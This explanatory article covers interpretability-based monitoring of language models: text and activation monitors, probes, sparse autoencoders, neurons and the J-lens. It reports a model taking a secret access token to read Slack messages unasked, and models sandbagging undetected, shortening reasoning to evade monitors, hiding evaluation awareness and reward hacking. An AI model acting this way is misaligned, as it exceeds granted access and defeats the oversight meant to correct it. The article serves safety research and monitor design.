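# Using findings about a language model's internal structure to monitor its safety risks

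## What developers monitor and what a model's internals are

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one short piece at a time. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it, but developers do not choose what those numbers mean. These models now write software, browse the internet and operate other programs with little supervision, so the companies that build them run monitors, which are automated checks that flag signs of trouble. Most monitors check text. Some check the numbers that the model computes while producing text, and these monitors depend on what researchers have learned about how a model arranges its internal activity.

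Knowledge of models' internals is patchy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. But a monitor can work with much less than full understanding, because it needs only one readable signal that reliably accompanies one kind of problem.

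### Two groups of risk, three places to look

Developers watch for misuse by users and for misbehaviour by the model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of misuse, an espionage campaign that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted in 2025. Suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude's coding tool to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation on its own.

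A model can misbehave without any attacker involved, and the field usually calls such misbehaviour misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, contains an example from a simulation of the company's own coding work. A user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra looked inside the running service's settings, took its secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. The user had not explicitly permitted any of this.

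Misuse and misbehaviour call for different evidence. In misuse, the request itself often reveals the problem, even if the user has tried to disguise it. In misbehaviour, the request is innocent, and a monitor has to judge what the model did and sometimes why. The safeguards differ too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Both products presumably have any tendency to misbehave that training left in the underlying model.

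Developers look for misbehaviour during training, in audits before release, and in live use. In training they typically catch reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Audits put a nearly finished model into invented situations to see what it does, but the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In live use the situations are real, but the monitor has to handle an enormous volume of activity while people wait for answers. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's activity within the company that involves tools, including training runs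 and evaluations, and it extended similar monitoring to customers' use when it released the model.

### Text monitors and internal monitors

All this depends on monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

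A text monitor, also known as a black-box monitor, reads only a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning. Researchers call this reasoning the chain of thought, and current models usually write it before they answer. OpenAI tested Astra with three text monitors: one that read the inputs and the chain of thought, one that read the inputs and the model's actions, and one that read everything. It runs the third kind in production. A model can also serve as its own text monitor. In Zhang and colleagues' self-assessment method, a short instruction follows each of Claude's responses, and Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, of what kind, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to add a few words.

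An internal monitor, also called a white-box monitor, reads the model's activations. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token of text.

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for the word "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. A second step then does further computation on each token's list separately. Each step adds its result to the list, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream, which every layer reads from. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the latest token into a score for every possible next token, picks one,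 adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A conversation of 1,000 tokens in a model with 80 layers therefore yields 80,000 of these lists, called activations, counting only one per layer and token.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that an activation holds a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but people can't interpret the raw numbers. Directions can help them do so. A direction is a fixed vector, with as many numbers as the activation, whose presence in an activation stands for a concept. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results measures how much of the direction the activation contains. If the direction has length 1, this sum is the projection of the activation onto the direction.

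Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and suppose researchers had established that the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for the concept "this is a test". At some layer the residual stream for one token is (3, 1, 2). Its projection is

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6.

The next layer adds (−1, 2, 0), which makes the residual stream (2, 3, 2). The projection rises by 1.0 to 3.6, so that layer has strengthened the concept. Another token's activation, (4, −3, 9), is larger, but its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, so it contains nothing of this concept. An internal monitor could use the projection as its score and raise an alarm when the score is high enough.

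*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline approach as a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations from one layer. Other methods start from the model's vocabulary. One is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-space is the set of activation patterns formed by combining a few J-lens vectors at a time.

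### How to score a monitor

A monitor usually gives each case a score, whatever kind of data it reads. The developer chooses a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm for any case that scores at or above it. The table shows ten invented cases, four harmful and six harmless, and the alarms that three different thresholds would produce.

| Case | Score | In truth | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.25 |
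|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | harmful | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| B | 0.80 | harmful | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| C | 0.70 | harmless | – | alarm | alarm |
| D | 0.60 | harmful | – | alarm | alarm |
| E | 0.50 | harmless | – | – | alarm |
| F | 0.40 | harmless | – | – | alarm |
| G | 0.30 | harmful | – | – | alarm |
| H | 0.20 | harmless | – | – | – |
| I | 0.15 | harmless | – | – | – |
| J | 0.05 | harmless | – | – | – |
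| **Detection rate** | | | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| **False alarm rate** | | | 0 of 6 (0%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful cases on which the monitor raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it does so. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lower it, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

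Researchers often want a single number that does not depend on the threshold. They usually use the AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The table has four harmful cases and six harmless ones, which make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Cases A and B each outscore all six harmless cases, D outscores five and G outscores three. The harmful case therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.83. A perfect monitor would reach 1, and one that guessed at random would average 0.5.

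The AUROC can mislead a developer who can tolerate few false alarms. A second monitor might give its highest score to a harmless case, the next four scores to the harmful cases, and the lowest five to the other harmless cases. Like the first monitor, it would score the harmful case above the harmless one in 20 of the 24 pairs. But with no false alarms allowed, it would catch none of the harmful cases, while the first monitor would catch half of them.

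On Claude Fable 5, the self-assessment method flags 78% of the potentially harmful conversations, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. These rates are measured against a stronger classifier's verdicts, so a harmful conversation that both systems failed to flag would not count as a miss.

### The shrinking evidence in written reasoning

For a time, the chain of thought looked like the best evidence about misbehaviour that anyone could expect to get. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at several AI companies and research organisations, described it as a rare opportunity to check a model's reasoning for intent to misbehave, and warned that the opportunity might be fragile. Later tests supported using the chain of thought this way. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors reading it outperformed monitors reading actions alone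 in practical settings, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information and Astra has more control over what it writes there. This claim is based on several measurements, which do not all measure the same thing.

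The most direct measure is the detection rate of the monitor that sees only inputs and chain of thought. This rate fell on OpenAI's standard tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the system card, notes that detection stayed almost perfect on some tests and declined mainly on those covering destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. Part of the reason for the decline is that Astra writes less before it answers, so a monitor has less to read.

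A separate test measures control, which is whether a model can make its chain of thought follow an instruction about how to reason. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can change its written reasoning on request could in principle also tailor it to a monitor.

AISI also measured what Astra can do without written reasoning. Using mathematics problems ranked by how long they take a person, it estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes, roughly ten times the earlier level. This is the least reliable of the figures, because AISI had limited time and warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI does not plan to offer customers the mode without reasoning. The ability still matters when reasoning is switched on, because a model can leave steps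 out of its written reasoning if it can do them internally.

OpenAI also tried to make Astra evade its monitors. In one test, just telling the model that its chain of thought was being monitored could lead it to shorten the chain disproportionately, and it occasionally evaded the monitor as a result. When told to sandbag (underperform on purpose), Astra could do so undetected, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging. When given a secret mathematics task on the side, Astra solved it, but a monitor that saw the full context and was set up to look for such a task caught it every time. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can still use its chain of thought for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful plan. The objection seems right, and it means that monitors can be relied on to catch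 less misbehaviour than OpenAI's inference suggests.

Nobody has established why monitorability fell. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and it rules out changes to the model's architecture as the source of the increase in control. It finds that control grew along with the ability to work without written reasoning. The commentary argues that rising capability is unlikely to explain a drop this large, and lists other possible causes, including training data that now describes how laboratories monitor their models. The cause matters for forecasting because, if capability alone is responsible, every stronger model will probably be harder to monitor.

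Anthropic has published less evidence, but it points the same way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. Lindsey gives no figure but refers readers to a test in the model's system card. The claim is about capability and does not show that Mythos 5.2 has hidden any misbehaviour. Lindsey nevertheless treats it, together with OpenAI's report, as a reason to improve and deploy internal monitors more urgently.

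Less readable reasoning also weakens other safety results. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's examples, such as taking a credential or bypassing an access control, are visible in the model's actions, so this improvement is probably mostly real. The evaluation-awareness rates in the same simulation, 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, come entirely from the chain of thought. They are better read as minimums, because they exclude cases where a model recognised a test but did not write that down.

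Text monitors are still indispensable. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough to catch without seeing the model's reasoning. Developers want internal monitors to help with the remaining cases, such as sandbagging, where a deliberate failure and an honest one can produce identical text. In September OpenAI listed activation monitoring among the alternatives it was investigating. By the end of October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) presented activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring system, followed by a model-based reviewer. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had adopted such probes earlier to detect misuse, but the systems it describes did not address misalignment.

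In at least one case, researchers have learned something from a model's activations that its text did not show. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations into written descriptions and found occasions when the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They then checked their findings with independent methods, because a fluent description of an activation can still be wrong.

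## Kinds of internal structure and four tests of a finding

An internal monitor looks for a particular structure in a model's activations. This can be a direction that researchers found by contrasting prompts, a feature that a second network learned, one of the model's own neurons, or the J-space, which starts from the words a model is ready to output. These structures differ mainly in how much labelled data researchers need to find them. After finding one, researchers still need more evidence to justify using it for monitoring.

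### Directions from contrasting prompts

The simplest method takes two groups of prompts, one where a concept is present and one where it is absent. Researchers run the model on both groups and subtract one average activation from the other:

v = (1/n) Σ a(present) − (1/m) Σ a(absent)

Here a is the activation at a chosen layer, n and m are the numbers of prompts in the two groups, and v is the difference of means. The invented direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "this is a test" could have come from just four prompts. Suppose two prompts from tests give the activations (4, 7, 1) and (6, 5, 3), which average (5, 6, 2). Two prompts from real use give (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2), which average (2, 2, 2). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number is 0 because its average is the same in both groups.

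In 2025 Anthropic researchers applied this method to character traits and called the results persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It automatically collects activations with and without the trait and takes the difference of their means. A developer can then monitor the trait by projecting new activations onto the vector, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it runs. A negative multiple suppresses the trait, which is useful when further training has accidentally changed a model's character. Later work built ten such vectors, one for each end of the five scales in a standard personality model, and found that they could be combined.

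A difference of means captures every average difference between the two groups, including ones the researchers did not intend. If the test prompts are also longer and more formal than the real ones, the resulting direction will partly represent length and formality.

### Features and neurons

Contrasting prompts can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to get a list of concepts without naming them first. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

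activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature in this activation, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages where it is strong. The rebuilding is never perfect, so the features contain less information than the original activation.

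Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. A neuron is one unit in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It computes a number from the residual stream, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous discouraging example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, so researchers must separate the concepts before they can study anything. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the field misread this evidence, but offers that view as a working hypothesis.

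Two studies from November 2026 make neurons look more usable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in an open-weight Llama model fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

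The other study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined an open-weight Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron firings on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A second model, given only a written description of a neuron, predicted with 95% accuracy whether that neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was easy because the alternatives were random text. The model depended most on the strongest firings, and the descriptions also fitted those best, so a monitor built on neurons should probably ignore weak firings.

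### Four premises between a structure and a monitor

Suppose researchers have found a direction, a feature or a neuron that seems to stand for a concept. The argument for building a monitor on it has four premises:

1. The concept can be read from the model's activations.
2. The model uses the concept to produce the behaviour that the developer wants to catch.
3. The concept looks the same in the situations where the monitor will run as in the data where researchers found it.
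4. The concept still looks the same after the developer changes the model.

A finding can fail any of these tests while passing the ones above it. Suppose the direction for "this is a test" separates test prompts from real ones almost perfectly, so the concept is readable. If researchers then remove the direction and the model behaves exactly as before, its good behaviour on tests evidently does not depend on this direction, and the finding fails on use.

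If the model instead behaves worse once the direction is removed, that is evidence that it was behaving well partly because it recognised the tests. But if all the test prompts were exam questions, the model may represent "this is a test" differently during a simulated coding job, and the monitor would miss it. Even a direction that works in both settings may stop working after the next round of training.

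Some monitors do not need the premise that the model uses the concepts it represents. If a user asks for help building a weapon, the request itself is harmful, so a monitor can flag it whether or not the model uses the concept. Monitoring the model's own misbehaviour is different, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone, as it must when it summarises a novel about a fraudster. A monitor for deception therefore needs a signal that correlates with deception by the model itself.

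Readability is the easiest premise to test, but the result depends on the probe. A sufficiently powerful classifier could learn to compute the concept itself from raw information in the activations, so we would learn little about the model from a high score. This is why researchers prefer simple probes, as Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. A probe can also be too simple. On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor improved AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points by letting a probe multiply two projections together, so a concept can evidently be present without lying along a single direction.

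### Readable but unused

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to interfere with the model's representation of it. They can remove the representation (ablation), push the model's activity along it (steering), or copy part of the model's activity from one run into another (patching).

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* reports a feature that passes. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to the attention step, where features for harm and refusal combined to draw attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The result is preliminary and covers one question format,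 but it ties a particular feature to a particular behaviour.

Many readable concepts have no such evidence behind them. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured how large the gap can be between what is readable in a model and what the model uses. It tested six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. The four kinds of task all used controlled answer formats. Some, for example, added distracting cues or set the right answer against one that the model had learned to favour.

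In each case Xun trained a probe to read the target variable from the residual stream. For comparison, he measured how well the model's output scores carried the same information. He then steered the model by adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction, and recorded how far the correct answer's score moved relative to that of its strongest competitor. He repeated this with vectors of the same length in random directions to estimate how much movement to expect by chance.

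The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size by step 1,000. The largest model's output scores started at 0.524, barely better than chance, and passed 0.9 only at the last snapshot. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer. It helped once, in the largest model at step 8,000, but that effect was gone by step 16,000. Chance would produce about two apparent effects among 48 comparisons at this threshold, so the single success is weak evidence that steering works.

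Xun also found that the target variable became much more prominent along the probe's direction during training, by a factor of 57 in the largest model, but the effect of steering did not grow to match. He attributes this to the model writing the variable into the residual stream more and more strongly while later computation makes little use of it. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) is consistent with this explanation, since it links a feature's influence to what later parts of the model do with it.

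Xun used the simplest possible intervention, a push along one direction at one layer, so a stronger or more distributed one might have worked. The study also used controlled answer formats, which are very different from an assistant writing code or holding a conversation. The measurements became noisier as the models grew, and for the two largest models the noise exceeded the largest effect in the study. A repeat on another model family, OLMo-2, showed a weaker form of the same pattern but covered only two model sizes.

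Xun overstates the results in concluding that they support probes as early-warning sensors "strongly and unconditionally". The probes were almost perfect at a stage when the models could hardly do the tasks, which suggests that the probes were detecting something simple about the prompts. Such a probe can reveal what is in a model's input, but it gives little warning of what the model will do. The probes were also tested only on further items from the same tasks, so the results don't show whether they would work on unfamiliar tasks.

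Tests of use can also make a neuron that the model uses look unused, because other neurons may take over its function when researchers switch it off. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, addresses this by removing neurons in rounds and searching again for backups after each round.

The same study tries to stop its probe from learning topics, such as weapons, instead of the mechanism that makes a model refuse. It labels examples by what the model did, and compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. Because this leaves out harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, the labels cannot separate topic from behaviour. The stronger evidence comes from the next stage, where the researchers patch the candidate neurons to confirm their role.

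### The same concept in a different context

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows how much a probe's performance can drop when the prompts change. The researchers trained probes for unsafe requests on four models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training prompts came from XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests. On XSTest the probes reached an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.931. The best classifier that used only the words reached 0.728, so the activations clearly contained information beyond the vocabulary.

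The researchers then tried the same probes on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that other people had written by a different method. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for a text classifier trained on the same XSTest data. For one model, the margins of error for the probe and the classifier overlapped. The probes also wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts, which sound dangerous. The researchers conclude that the probes respond to apparent harmfulness. A developer who had tested only on XSTest would have had good reason to think that the probes detected actual harmfulness.

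A finding from one layer can also fail at another layer of the same model. In small models, *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that a direction for self-harm from an early layer does not work at late layers. Scores for the same concept also differed by 0.12 to 0.17 AUROC between two datasets, which the study attributes to label quality and the mix of texts. Shone and Dunlap, by contrast, found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Both results can be true if each neuron's contribution keeps its meaning but different neurons distinguish self-harm from other topics at later layers.

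A direction may also stop working when the model changes. Lee and Kondor prove that two models can produce identical outputs even though their final-layer activations use different coordinates. In the simplest case, the second model swaps the first two numbers of every activation. The first model's direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) then gives wrong scores on the second model, where the correct direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

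### Which structure makes the best detector

When labelled examples are available, ordinary probes have been hard to outperform. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data more accurately than classifiers using sparse autoencoder features, and needed less compute. There was some reason to expect the sparse autoencoder features to help, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts might carry over to new data better than one that can use anything in the activation. The team then scaled back its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

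Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Sparse autoencoders had looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that classifiers built on features did not consistently perform best under difficult conditions, where they might have been expected to help. They also warn that how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

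Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that DeepMind's experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, not whether sparse autoencoders work, so even a perfect set of features might not produce a better classifier. He would prefer a test in which a person who understands the features decides which ones the classifier may use. The DeepMind researchers replied that they would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that a clear gap suggested the features had missed the right concept. Marks seems right about what the experiment measured, but a developer choosing a detector for harmful requests would still have been better off with the probe.

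Another participant in the same discussion reported that directions from linear probes classify well but cannot be used for steering, while directions computed as a difference of means work for both. If that holds generally, Xun's results may partly reflect his choice of probe directions.

Neurons have an advantage when there are no labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built detectors for harmful text from neurons in open-weight models, without training anything. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages where they fire most, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. The detectors generally beat keyword and similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders also need no labels, but they require training a large second network first.

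Besides detection, Shone and Dunlap used the neurons to steer models, and this worked about as well as trained methods did, which suggests that many of the neurons influence behaviour. They also compared the neurons of further-trained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden. When they examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, most of the unlearning methods appeared to have concealed the knowledge instead of removing it. Judging those models by their answers alone would have meant overestimating their safety.

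Both of the large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure the results. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Developers can build monitors before a full decomposition exists, though neither change shows that one is impossible.

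A monitor may lack labelled data for the behaviour that matters most. Marks gives the example of distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what people believe. The two give the same answers whenever people are right, so a probe trained only on correct answers could learn to track either the model's beliefs or people's. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this. One commenter doubted that such cases would come up often, because a developer could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

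## A worked case: the words a model is ready to say

The J-lens needs no labelled examples, because it takes its list of concepts from the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) uses it to argue that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of processing that it cannot. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers edited the representations to see whether the model's answers would change, and examined the lens's readings while models misbehaved. The title refers to a neuroscientific theory of conscious access, but the paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

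### From an activation to a list of words

A model scores possible next tokens by multiplying its final-layer activation by the unembedding, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to an activation from a middle layer. This assumes that the middle layer already uses the final layer's coordinates, which is less accurate for earlier layers.

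The J-lens translates the activation into final-layer coordinates before applying the table. To find the translation, researchers calculate how much each number in the final-layer activation, at the same token or a later one, changes when one number in the activation at some layer and token rises slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of these amounts, with one row and one column for each number in an activation. It is accurate only for small changes, because the layers in between are not linear.

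The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general tendency to talk about a concept, and the particular use it makes of that concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the first, so they averaged the Jacobian over starting positions, over all the same or later positions, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, which resembled the text that models train on. This gives one matrix per layer:

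J = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at the chosen layer and token t, and h_final(t′) is the final-layer activation at token t′. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J, apply the model's usual final normalisation, and multiply the result by the unembedding to get a score for each word. The top-scoring words are a short list of those the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

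Suppose activations had only two numbers and the vocabulary had only two words, "spider" with the vector (1, 0) and "ant" with the vector (0, 1). In one prompt, a change to the first number triples in size by the final layer, and in another it stays the same size. A change to the second number stays the same size in both. J averages these effects, so it doubles the first number and leaves the second alone. For the activation (1, 1), J gives (2, 1). If we skip normalisation, "spider" scores 2 and "ant" scores 1, and the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities gives "spider" a probability of about 73%.

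e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73%.

The logit lens leaves out J, so both words score 1 and get 50% each. It misses the model's leaning towards "spider" because that leaning comes from what later layers do with the first number.

Each word also has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which comes from passing the word's unembedding vector backwards through J. In the example, these vectors are (2, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "ant", and multiplying them by the activation gives the same scores of 2 and 1. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, because averaging is linear, a word's averaged vector is still the direction in which a small step raises that word's average score fastest. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to read a concept and to steer the model towards it.

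The J-lens takes little compute to build. Researchers compute J once per model, and Gurnee and colleagues found that using as few as 10 passages produced a better lens than the existing alternatives. They compared the methods on six sets of prompts where the model had to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered the concept more often than the logit lens on all six, by a modest margin on two and a substantial one on four. The tuned lens, another alternative, learns its translation by predicting the model's final output, and it tended to show the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

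The difference also appears in a small open model. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The J-lens shows "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

### What counts as the J-space

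A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some mixture of J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation at all. To say something informative, the definition has to limit the mixture. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors can produce when added together with no negative weights:

activation = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c at least 0

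Each v is the J-lens vector of a different word, and k is usually no more than 25.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace, because it doesn't always contain the sum of two of its members. In the two-word example with k set to 1, it consists of two rays, one through (2, 0) and one through (0, 1). Both points belong to it, but their sum, (2, 1), does not. With k set to 25, the sum of two activations built from different words could require 50 vectors. As a result, no single fixed projection can extract an activation's J-space part. An algorithm has to search for the best few vectors each time, and its answer is approximate.

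The researchers found the limit of 25 by adding J-lens vectors to their reconstruction of an activation until the next one helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25 vectors, which together explained at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained. Several vectors may stand for variants of one concept, so 25 vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present at any one time.

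In Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly noise for the first third of the layers. They become coherent about 38% of the way through the model and stay coherent until about 92%. The experiments below use the layers between these two points. In later layers, the readings mostly show the next word the model will write.

### Report and control

To test whether the model uses a representation, Gurnee and colleagues mostly swapped one concept for another. In the two-word example, the activation (4, 0) contains 2 units of the "spider" vector and none of the "ant" vector. Swapping these amounts gives (0, 2), which contains no "spider" and 2 units of "ant". In a real model, the swap leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

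The researchers first tested the model's reports. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was near the top of the J-lens reading just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". Swapping any direction that represents the sport might have had the same effect, so the researchers built directions for concepts without using the J-lens and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the direction's variance, but swapping along it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the J-lens vectors themselves.

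Control works less well. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, it did so, and "orange" was the top word in the reading at several layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the readings included "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". It wrote only the sentence about the painting. An instruction to ignore a concept reduced its presence but did not eliminate it.

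In these tests, mentioning a concept in the prompt, with no instruction attached, was often enough to put it in the J-space. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever "fraud" appeared in the J-space reading would therefore probably raise one whenever a user asked about fraud.

### Reasoning with the J-space

The experiments on reasoning use questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. "Spider" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's reading although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swapping the middle step for a random alternative from the same category produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

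Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and works out the number from it. If the "spider" vector partly contained "8", and the animal swap simply inserted a new answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers then repeated the split between the J-space part and the remainder on 90 questions. The J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases and the remainder in 28%. When they also held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of cases. So most of the remainder's influence evidently came from later layers rebuilding the concept inside the J-space.

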